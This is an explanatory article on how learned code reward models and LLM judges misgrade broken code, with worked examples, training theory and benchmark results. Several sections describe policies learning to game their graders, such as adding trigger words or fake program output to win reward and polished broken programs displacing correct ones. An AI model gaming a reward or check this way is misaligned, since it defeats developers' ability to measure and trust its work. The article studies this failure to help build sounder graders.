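# How learned code reward models and LLM judges reward plausible but broken code

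## Grading programs by running them and by reading them

Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write programs from a description in ordinary English. One way to check whether such a program works is to run it on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The other is to give its text to a second neural network, called a code grader, which returns a score or a verdict without running anything. Developers train some code graders, called learned reward models, specifically for scoring. Others, called LLM judges, are general-purpose LLMs prompted to assess the code.

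A code grader judges a program only by its text, so it can score a broken program that looks right above a working one. Researchers have looked for this failure in benchmarks, controlled experiments and training runs, and nearly all of them use test results to decide which programs are broken.

### Functional correctness and test-based rewards

A program is functionally correct if it does what its specification asks. Nobody can check that on every possible input, so in practice researchers count a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, each of which runs it on one input and checks the result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for this standard in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The common alternative was to measure how closely a program's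 text resembled a reference solution, using scores such as BLEU. But a programming problem has many correct solutions that share little text, and Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped considerably, which made the scores a poor guide to whether a program worked.

A test-based reward turns the outcome of running a program into a number that a training algorithm can use. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assigns +1 if the program passes every test, −0.3 if it fails a test, −0.6 if it crashes while running, and −1 if it does not compile. Many other systems use only two values, pass and fail.

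Take a function that must merge intervals that overlap or touch, so that [1,2] and [2,3] become [1,3]. This version has a bug:

```python
def merge(intervals):
    # Merges overlapping and touching intervals.
    # All edge cases are handled.
    merged_intervals = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged_intervals and start < merged_intervals[-1][1]:
            merged_intervals[-1][1] = max(merged_intervals[-1][1], end)
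        else:
            merged_intervals.append([start, end])
    return merged_intervals
```

This one is correct:

```python
def merge(a):
    r = []
    for s, e in sorted(a):
        if r and s <= r[-1][1]: r[-1][1] = max(r[-1][1], e)
        else: r.append([s, e])
    return r
```

The broken version has "less than" where it needs "less than or equal", so it leaves [1,2] and [2,3] separate. Suppose the test suite holds an overlapping pair, a pair with a gap between them, and an empty list. Both programs pass and earn +1. If the suite also includes a touching pair, the broken version's reward drops to −0.3. The broken version is a near-miss program, meaning a wrong program that passes most tests and differs little from a correct one. Its descriptive names and false comment are surface features, which have no effect on what the program does. They therefore don't change its test results,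 but a code grader reads them along with the rest of the program.

### Learned reward models

A learned reward model takes a problem and a candidate program and outputs one number. It is usually trained on pairs of programs for the same problem, with the better one labeled. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used tests to label the pairs, marking a program that passed all of them as preferred over one that failed any.

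The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts the two scores into a probability:

$$P(c^{+} \succ c^{-} \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q, c^{+}) - r(q, c^{-})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $c^{+}$ the preferred program, $c^{-}$ the rejected one, and $r$ the model's score. The sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model to make the following loss as small as possible on average over all pairs:

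$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(q, c^{+}) - r(q, c^{-})\big)$$

Suppose a model scores the correct merging function 0.5 and the broken one 2.5. The difference is −2, so the formula gives the correct program a 12% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 2.13. If the scores were swapped, the chance would be 88% and the loss 0.13.

The loss is low when the model scores the program that passed well above the program that failed. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a raw score of 2.5 does not by itself mean that a program probably works. The formula also does not refer to what the programs do when they run. The model can therefore lower the loss by using any property of the text that tends to go with passing, whether that is a correct boundary condition or neat code. The labels also miss any bug that the tests miss. If the test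 suite lacks a touching pair, both merging functions pass, so they never form a training pair and the model gets no signal about the difference between them.

Some reward models output something closer to a probability. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to judge, by answering YES or NO, whether a coding agent (a language model that edits a software project over many steps) had resolved its task. Their score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so it falls between 0 and 1.

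### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no training of its own. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) describes it as a single prompt that combines the programming task, one or more candidate programs, and an instruction to judge them. In point-wise judging, the model gets one program and returns a verdict or a score, while in pair-wise judging it gets two and picks the better one. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies, adds list-wise judging, where the model ranks more than two candidates. The prompt can also name criteria, such as correctness or readability, and can supply a reference solution, though many judges work without one.

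For the broken merging function, a judge might return "correct", or 9 out of 10, or a preference for it over the terse version. It may add an explanation, but this is more text from the same model and adds no evidence from running the code. Written scores also tend to be coarse. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested both kinds of grader on about 8,900 pairs of programs and attributed part of the weakness of models that write out their assessment to this coarseness.

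### What developers do with the scores

Developers use code graders to rank models, to pick one program out of several, and to train.

To rank coding models, evaluators compare the quality of the code each one writes. Human experts are the obvious judges, but He and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of software-engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and specialised knowledge it requires. An LLM judge is a cheaper substitute for these experts.

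In best-of-N sampling, the policy (the model that writes the code) produces N programs for one problem, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Chen and colleagues found that a version of their Codex model solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each, while at least one of 100 attempts passed the tests on 77.5% of them. When they chose one of the 100 without running tests, by taking the program whose words the policy was most confident in on average, they solved 44.5%. A better grader could raise that figure to at most 77.5%.

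In reinforcement learning, the policy writes programs, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader's scores therefore affect what the policy writes in future, as well as which of its existing programs a developer keeps.

### Why tests are often unavailable

A test suite could do all three jobs, if one existed. Zhu and colleagues trained on a collection of 24,000 problems with verified tests, but such collections typically draw on programming contests and are hard to extend. Synthetic collections run to more than 400,000 problems, but they lack solutions known to be correct, which makes it hard to write complete tests, especially for corner cases. Testing is also slower than using a reward model. Selecting the best of N candidates by execution means generating tests and then running every candidate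 in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps untrusted code from doing damage. A reward model needs one pass through the network per candidate, and Zhu and colleagues report results comparable to test-based selection at a tenth of the latency.

Paul and colleagues point out that test feedback requires self-contained code that runs, and that code without outside dependencies is rare in practice. The requirement also rules out most code in languages such as Rust, Go and Swift, where the compiler works on whole modules. In their survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) sort programming tasks by how hard they are to test. Testing takes few resources for short programs written from a description and many for fixes to issues in a large project. Code completion often yields fragments that cannot run at all. They recommend basing the reward on execution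 wherever tests exist and using learned scores as a supplement.

*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports training a reward model on pass/fail results even though test cases were available for every coding prompt. It explains that some prompts had few tests with incomplete coverage, which made the raw results noisy. Shum and colleagues add that pass/fail feedback cannot distinguish a nearly correct program from other failed attempts. Some learned rewards have since matched or beaten tests as a training signal.

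### Measuring a grader's mistakes

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | The grader passes a broken program | It passes 10 of 50 broken programs: a rate of 20% |
| False rejection | The grader fails a correct program | It fails 5 of 50 correct programs: a rate of 10% |
| Pairwise accuracy | How often the better of two programs gets the higher score | It orders 80 of 100 pairs correctly: 80%, where guessing gives 50% |
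| AUC (area under the curve) | The chance that a random correct program outscores a random broken one | Correct programs score 0.9 and 0.4, broken ones 0.6 and 0.2: three of the four combinations are in order, so 0.75 |
| Expected calibration error | The average gap between the score and the share of programs at that score that are correct | It scores every program 0.9 and 60% are correct: an error of 0.3 |

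Papers differ on whether they call a false acceptance a false positive, because "positive" can mean a correct program or a detected bug. Computing either error rate also requires a score above which a program passes, and someone has to choose it because a Bradley-Terry model does not supply one.

The same grader can do well on one measure and badly on another. A grader that passes every program has no false rejections but a false acceptance rate of 100%. One that scores every correct program 0.99 and every broken one 0.98 has a perfect AUC but is badly calibrated. Pairwise accuracy normally compares two answers to the same problem, whereas AUC can pool programs from all problems. A grader can therefore get a good pooled AUC by scoring easy problems high and hard ones low, even if it cannot tell a correct merging function from a broken one. Best-of-N depends only on which program scores highest,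 but reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the scores, so Shum and colleagues report AUC and calibration error alongside best-of-N results.

### Where tests give the wrong verdict

Every measure in the table requires knowing which programs are correct. In practice, this is determined by running tests, which pass some incorrect programs and fail some correct ones.

A broken program can pass a test suite that covers too few cases. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) describes a program that had to maintain two arrays and sometimes copy one onto the other. It made both names refer to the same list instead of copying, so a later change to one array also changed the other. The program passed all 16 tests in an automatically generated and filtered suite but failed 4 of the 8 reference tests. The bug appears only when a test copies one array onto the other, updates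 one, and then queries the other, and none of the generated tests combined those steps.

Test suites written by experts have gaps too. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, examined 20,375 programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. Coding agents wrote difficult tests from the problem statement and one reference solution, without access to the official tests or the programs being audited. A program counted as buggy only if its output contradicted a consensus of accepted solutions on an input that a separate check had confirmed was legal. One agent's tests exposed 589 buggy programs (2.9%), and the tests from five agents together exposed at least 906 (about 4.4%). These are lower bounds because a bug that no agent triggered was not counted. The official suites were still stronger than the first agent's tests, which missed 1,136 of the programs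 that AtCoder had rejected.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) observes that an extra test can only reduce the number of incorrect programs that pass, but it can also fail correct ones, for instance because its input is too large to process in the time allowed. Over-specific tests also fail correct programs. A test that expects the merged intervals as tuples, when the specification doesn't define the format, fails the correct merging function. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, traces both errors in real software projects, passing incorrect programs and failing correct ones, to tests that developers wrote for one specific issue.

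In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. In SWE-bench Pro, models make changes to real software projects, and hidden tests grade the changes. OpenAI had recommended it in February, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), as the replacement for an older benchmark. For the audit, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks inside their repositories, and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

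Some faulty tests enforced implementation details that the prompt never mentioned, so working solutions failed. Others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete solutions passed. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent route. In the remaining cases, the prompt either omitted requirements that the tests checked or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so any faults among the other 445 would raise the total. The engineers knew the tasks had been flagged, which may have raised their count, although they had to form their own judgment before consulting the automated analysis.

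These faults distort the measured error rates of code graders. If a thin test suite passes a broken program, a grader that correctly fails the program is recorded as making a false rejection. A grader that correctly passes a program is recorded as making a false acceptance if an over-strict suite fails it. For contest problems with expert-written tests, the AtCoder figures suggest treating differences of two or three percentage points with caution. The margin has to be much larger for tasks from real software projects, because nearly a third of a leading benchmark turned out to be faulty.

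## Why small grading errors grow under selection and training

Researchers usually measure a code grader's error rates on a fixed collection of programs. Developers then use the grader to discard the programs it rejects, keep the top scorer out of a hundred, or train the policy to write more of whatever scores well. Each use shifts the collection towards high-scoring programs, including the broken ones that the grader overrates. The final share of broken code can therefore be far larger than the measured error rate.

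### When most attempts are broken

Take an invented judge that accepts 90% of correct programs and 30% of broken ones, and a policy that solves each problem 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 programs, 200 are correct, and the judge accepts 180 of them. It also accepts 240 of the 800 broken ones. Only 180 of the 420 accepted programs, or 43%, are correct. On harder problems, which the policy solves 5% of the time, the judge accepts 45 correct programs and 285 broken ones, so 14% of the accepted programs are correct. In general,

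$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{a\,s}{a\,s + b\,(1-s)}$$

where $a$ is the share of correct programs that the judge accepts, $b$ its false acceptance rate, and $s$ the policy's solve rate.

The judge makes both kinds of error at the same rates on the hard problems, and its overall accuracy falls only from 74% to 71%. But broken programs now outnumber correct ones by 19 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. At this 5% solve rate, the judge would have to cut its false acceptance rate from 30% to below 5% for half of the programs it accepts to be correct, and to about 0.5% for nine in ten to be correct.

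Sampling until the judge accepts a program doesn't help either. If the judge's errors are independent from one program to the next, the first accepted program still has a 43% or 14% chance of being correct, however many were rejected before it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Stroebl and colleagues that false acceptances by unit tests also limit what repeated sampling can achieve, regardless of how much compute is used.

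### The highest score in a large sample

Best-of-N keeps only the top-scoring program, so a single rare grading error can determine which program it selects. Suppose 1% of a policy's programs are broken but get the highest score the grader ever gives. The chance that a draw of $N$ programs contains at least one of them is $1 - 0.99^N$, which is about 10% for a draw of 10 and 63% for a draw of 100.

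Drawing more programs also makes it more likely that at least one is correct, so accuracy rises before it falls. In the invented example, suppose 20% of the programs are correct and 79% are broken programs that the grader always scores below the correct ones. Best-of-N then succeeds when the draw includes at least one correct program and none of the overrated 1%, which has probability $0.99^N - 0.79^N$. This probability is 20% for one program, reaches 81% for 10, and peaks at 83% for 14. It falls to 37% for 100 programs, about the same as for 2.

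Shum and colleagues observed such a decline in some of their reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, which picked worse solutions as the number of candidates grew. They attribute this to unfamiliar candidates, which appear more often in larger samples, and note that one mistakenly high score for a failed attempt can distort the result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect graders and tests, cites a theoretical result that the accuracy a developer can reach by sampling more depends on how many correct answers the grader still accepts when its threshold is strict enough to reject almost all wrong ones. Experiments with small samples cannot predict that accuracy because they seldom reach the extreme scores.

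### Where training ends up

Training a policy on a grader's scores works like best-of-N without a fixed N. To keep the policy from changing too much, developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the standard form of this objective. With a grader's score $r(y)$ as the reward for program $y$, the aim for a single problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

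$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average score. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the best policy is the one at which the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ equals the same constant $\lambda$:

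$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta = \lambda$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each program's new probability is its starting probability times an exponential of its score. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same form for a single training step. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A program that the starting model never writes stays at zero.

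Now take an invented policy whose programs fall into three groups: 30% are correct and score 0.85, 68% are plainly broken and score 0.15, and 2% are broken but polished and score 0.90. The formula gives these results:

| β | Correct | Plainly broken | Polished but broken | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 68% | 2% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 46% | 51% | 3% | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.2% | 10% | 0.85 |
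| 0.05 | 85% | under 0.1% | 15% | 0.86 |
| 0.02 | 55% | under 0.1% | 45% | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 9% | under 0.1% | 91% | 0.90 |

This grader looks excellent before training. It scores the correct program higher in 97% of pairs of one correct and one broken program, because 68 of every 70 broken programs are plainly broken. At a β of 0.1, training removes nearly all of these. The only score difference left is then the polished programs' lead of 0.05 over correct ones. At a β of 0.01, this lead multiplies the odds of a polished program against a correct one by $e^5$, or about 148.

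Average accuracy therefore does not limit the damage, because it weights each error by how often the policy makes it at the start, and training changes those frequencies. The average score also keeps rising down the table, so a developer who watches only the score gets no warning. The formula describes the end point of training. A real run may stop well before it, but a longer run with a weak penalty goes further in that direction.

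The rise and fall of the correct share is an example of overoptimization. The standard reference is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) credit it with deriving scaling laws for such failures in training on human feedback, where the reward models give continuous scores. They note that Dorner and colleagues (2025) later examined how grading errors affect repeated sampling.

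A developer can round the scores to pass or fail. Cai and colleagues report that many training systems use pass/fail rewards to make the grader harder to exploit. In the example, correct and polished programs would then both earn 1, and training would preserve their ratio of 15 to 1. The correct share would level off at 94%, however weak the penalty. But rounding helps less on hard problems. If the policy starts with 1% correct programs and 2% polished ones, only a third of its final programs are correct.

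### Accurate scores that teach little

Learning can also stall even with a perfectly accurate grader, according to a result by Razin and colleagues cited in *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026), a study of how best to train code graders. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. If every correct program scores 0.51 and every broken one 0.50, pairwise accuracy is 100%, yet at a β of 0.1 training raises the share of correct programs only from 30% to 32%. Lowering β speeds up learning but also magnifies the lead of any overrated program. Some training algorithms rescale the scores within each group of programs, which reduces the problem but also magnifies meaningless differences when the programs are equally good.

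Shum and colleagues looked beyond ranking because two of their graders improved best-of-N by nearly the same amount, 4.7% and 4.5%, but training was steady with the first and collapsed with the second. Their AUCs differed by 0.095, and the first was about three times better calibrated. To explain the difference, they compare the update that a grader's scores produce with the update that true correctness would produce. Each program contributes to the update in proportion to its score, so a failed attempt with the top score carries the most weight in its group, and the worse program in every misordered pair outweighs the better one.

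Calibration helps only if the scores also separate correct programs from broken ones, so their claim that a perfectly calibrated grader gives the right update on average is too strong. If 30% of programs are correct, a grader that scores every program 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but equal rewards give the policy no direction.

### Random errors

The overrated programs discussed so far shared a feature that the policy could learn to produce, but errors can also be random. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on the problem and the answer itself. For example, a judge that passes a random 30% of broken programs makes random errors, while one that passes broken programs with confident comments makes systematic errors.

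Under random errors, the invented judge from the first example gives a correct program an average reward of 0.9 and a broken one 0.3. The difference, 0.6, is Youden's index:

$$J = a - b$$

Whatever the solve rate, a correct program earns three times as much reward on average as a broken one. Training therefore pushes the policy toward correct programs even on hard problems, where 86% of the programs that the judge accepts are broken. A judge that is poor at filtering out broken programs can still be usable for training.

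Rad and colleagues worked out how this plays out in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. The policy writes several programs for one problem, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes programs with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct program and one kind of broken program, the share of broken programs $p$ changes over time as

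$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, $p$ shrinks towards zero. If $J$ is zero, training has no direction, and if $J$ is negative, broken programs take over. Noise would then change the speed of learning but not its outcome. The result assumes pass/fail rewards, random errors, small training steps, no drift penalty, and a policy that already writes a correct program now and then.

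To test it, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, it solved the following shares:

| Correct programs rewarded | Broken programs rewarded | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
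| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning follows the sign of $J$, as the theory predicts. It is still unclear whether noise changes the final outcome, because the noisier runs were behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues do not claim to know where those runs would have ended.

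In the two rows with a $J$ of 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for the last stage of learning, but those formulas predict faster progress with the lenient grader, which never rejects a correct program but did worse. The equation for $dp/dt$ explains the result better if applied to the start of training. When 87% of programs are broken and the lenient grader rewards most of them, a correct program earns little more than the average reward. At that point $\sigma(p)$ is 0.19 for the strict grader and 0.44 for the lenient one, so training is more than twice as fast with the strict grader.

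With a drift penalty, random noise also lowers the final share of correct programs. The optimum derived earlier multiplies the odds of a correct program by $e^{J/\beta}$. A hypothetical policy that starts at 20% correct with a β of 0.2 would reach 97% with a perfect grader and 83% with the judge whose $J$ is 0.6. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for GRPO, where the penalty and the reward balance before the policy becomes fully correct.

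Gupta and Joshi report that, in experiments on mathematics problems, tolerance of grading errors also varies between models. When one team reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, with a fixed training budget and a drift penalty, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, though part of that loss may come from the training setup.

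If the error rates are known, a developer can undo random noise on average. Cai and colleagues replace the observed reward $\tilde{R}$ with

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R} - b}{a - b}$$

For the invented judge, an accepted program earns 1.17 and a rejected one −0.5, so correct programs average 1 and broken ones 0. The correction assumes that $a$ is larger than $b$ and that both rates are the same for every problem and answer. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real graders can violate the second condition, for instance when a stock phrase raises the chance of acceptance. The formula then corrects the average rate, but answers containing the phrase keep their advantage.

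### Systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues planted systematic errors in an otherwise exact checker and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of decimal numbers. With the exact checker, the models improved from about 20% correct to 90%. In some runs, the altered checker also accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in these runs levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% under the exact checker.

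Both words earned the same reward, but the models learned to use them differently. They put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound arithmetic, but with "python" they wrote something resembling code, followed by an invented output. That habit was rewarded every time, whereas careful arithmetic is rewarded only when the sum is right.

To predict which triggers are harmful, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average true quality of the answers that contain it, relative to the other answers to the same problem. They measured it for a range of three-word phrases and trained a model with each phrase as the trigger. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rare ones died out. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first, because they spread along with the correct answers.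 If the same holds for code, tidy comments that mostly accompany correct programs would cause a plateau, since the policy would gain nothing more from fixing its remaining bugs, but comments that the policy writes instead of checking its code would be more dangerous.

The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In another set of runs, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, much as a code grader might pass programs that are almost correct. Accuracy reached a plateau, and by about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range to cover only errors on one side of the right answer. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse, apparently because the reward consistently pulled them towards answers on that side.

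Systematic false rejections did much less damage than false acceptances. One checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then recovered. A policy can learn to avoid unfair rejections and still answer correctly, but one that learns to trigger false acceptances no longer needs correct answers to earn reward.

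Using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough to raise the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

Systematic grading errors do not always grow during training. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks, rewarding it either with the original tests, about three per task, or with about a hundred newer ones. The original tests accept the same wrong programs every time, so their errors are systematic. Over 400 steps, they rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the newer tests, and an audit found real bugs in about 48% of these. Yet the model trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on unseen tasks than the one trained with the newer tests. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow, even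 when Zhang doubled the length of training.

Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the model already made rather than teaching it a new trick. In the largest group of bugs examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, and a wrong program that passed received no more reward than a correct one. By contrast, if a grader gives higher scores to code with confident comments, the same comment works on every problem and can raise a broken program's score above a correct one's. Zhang studied small models in short training runs and makes no claim beyond that scale.

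A policy can exploit even a repeatable trigger only if it finds it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight biases planted in LLM judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. In the arithmetic experiments, policies also did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for exploitable errors the field's largest gap. The equation from Rad and colleagues covers only random errors. The formula for the drift penalty covers systematic errors, but a developer has to supply the share of polished broken programs and their scores. None of the three training experiments provides these numbers for a code grader, because Rad and colleagues flipped test verdicts at random, Egashira and colleagues planted their triggers, and Zhang's errors came from test suites. Researchers still need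 to measure how often policies write polished broken programs and how often real graders score them above correct ones.

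## How often graders recognise broken programs

The most direct way to measure a real grader's errors is to run model-written programs against tests and count how often the grader agrees with the results. In the studies below, nobody had altered the programs to mislead the grader or trained a policy on its scores. The error rates are therefore a baseline, measured before selection or training makes overrated programs more common.

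Two benchmarks from 2024 test whether judges recognise broken programs. CodeJudge-Eval has 1,860 items and requires a verdict on one program at a time, while the coding part of JudgeBench has 73 pairs of one correct and one broken answer. Newer judges score close to the maximum on JudgeBench. *CodeJudgeBench*, a newer benchmark, tested six reasoning models (models that write out a long analysis before they answer), which scored between 93% and 98% on JudgeBench but only between 68% and 82% on its own code-generation pairs. The paper attributes the gap to harder problems and to subtler mistakes in the broken programs, which stronger models wrote.

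### Building pairs of good and bad answers

*CodeJudgeBench* takes its problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 contest tasks published between May 2023 and April 2025. For code generation, seven Claude, Gemini and Qwen models wrote several solutions per problem. A solution counted as good if it passed every test and bad otherwise. *CodeJudgeBench* then paired a randomly chosen good solution with a randomly chosen bad one. Problems where every attempt passed or every attempt failed were dropped, which left 2,103 pairs.

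For code repair, the models received a failed solution with its error message and tried to fix it. Each of the 2,409 repair pairs contains a fix that passes the tests and one that doesn't. For test writing, a model received a problem and an input and had to predict the correct output. Each of the 840 test-writing pairs contains a correct prediction for one input and a wrong prediction for another.

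An illustration in the paper's first version shows how little can separate the two programs in a pair. The task is to count how many entries of a list belong to its most frequent values. The broken solution counts how often each value occurs, stores the highest count as `max_freq`, and ends with this line:

```python
return sum(f for f in freq.values() if f != max_freq)
```

The broken program has "not equal" where it needs "equal". For the list [4, 4, 1, 1, 2, 2], where every value occurs twice, it returns 0 instead of the correct answer, 6. For [1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3] it returns 3, which is correct only because the value 3 occurs three times and the other two values together also occur three times. The same illustration presents this second list as an example of a good test, but a judge that traced the program on that input alone would find nothing wrong.

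General-purpose judges saw both programs, wrote their own solution, and then chose one of the two programs, with no ties allowed. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average over the two orders.

### Accuracy of the 26 judges

A selection of the results, where guessing gives 50%:

| Judge | Kind | Code generation | Code repair | Test writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 82% | 85% | 79% |
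| Claude 4 Sonnet | Reasoning | 79% | 83% | 77% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 71% | 72% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Non-reasoning | 58% | 66% | 53% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Non-reasoning, trained to judge | 59% | 59% | 49% |
| Self-Taught-70B | Non-reasoning, trained to judge | 57% | 60% | 52% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Learned reward model | 58% | 52% | 57% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | Learned reward model | 54% | 46% | 59% |

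Even the best judge preferred the broken program in 18% of the code-generation comparisons. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the two 70-billion-parameter judges by 12 to 14 points on code generation, but by only 2 to 5 points on test writing.

*CodeJudgeBench* attributes the reasoning models' lead to self-checking. That is plausible, but Qwen3-8B also differs from the larger judges in its underlying model and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate reasoning. The effect of training a model to judge is easier to isolate, because RM-R1-32B is the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with extra training as a judge. It averaged 62.6% over the three tasks, against 67.7% for the model it started from. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 1.6 points below its own starting model. *CodeJudgeBench* suggests that the extra training data contained too little code and mostly taught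 general human preferences.

The learned reward models did worst. AceCodeRM was trained on about 89,000 pairs of good and bad programs from GPT-4o, yet on code repair its smaller version chose the broken fix more often than the working one. On the 738 repair pairs that strong judges found easiest, it was right only 37% of the time, too far below 50% to be chance. The paper doesn't say why the failing fixes scored higher, but the repairs may have been too unlike the programs AceCodeRM learned from.

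Scores in the benchmark's "hard" category exaggerate how badly judges do on difficult problems, because the category contains the pairs that the best judges most often got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% on the easy code-generation pairs and 62% on the hard ones. The first version instead sorted pairs by the difficulty of the contest problem, and the same judge scored 92% on easy problems and 78% on hard ones.

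The model that wrote the programs mattered about as much. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct program in 91% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 81% of pairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 70% of its own. All eight judges in this comparison did best on Claude's programs, and seven did worst on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. *CodeJudgeBench* suggests that coding style or formatting influenced the judges. Another possibility is that stronger models' broken programs are closer to correct code. If so, judges will do worse as coding models improve, unless the judges improve too.

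The differences widen when a judge has to make several comparisons. In a best-of-N test with five programs per problem, *CodeJudgeBench* counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every broken one. Guessing would succeed half the time against one broken program and one time in sixteen against four. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 82% of the time when judging programs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 42% of the time when judging its own.

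### Single scores, answer order and comments

Judges did worse when they scored each program separately on a scale of one to five. Each judge gave tied scores to between 37% and 60% of the pairs. QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, the broken one higher in 7%, and both the same in 47%. When its scores differed, it was right 86% of the time. Breaking its ties with a coin flip would give an accuracy of about 69%, compared with 76% when it compared the programs side by side. The coarse scale therefore caused most of its problem. That isn't true of every judge, since R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored the broken program higher in 31% of pairs and the correct one higher in only 21%.

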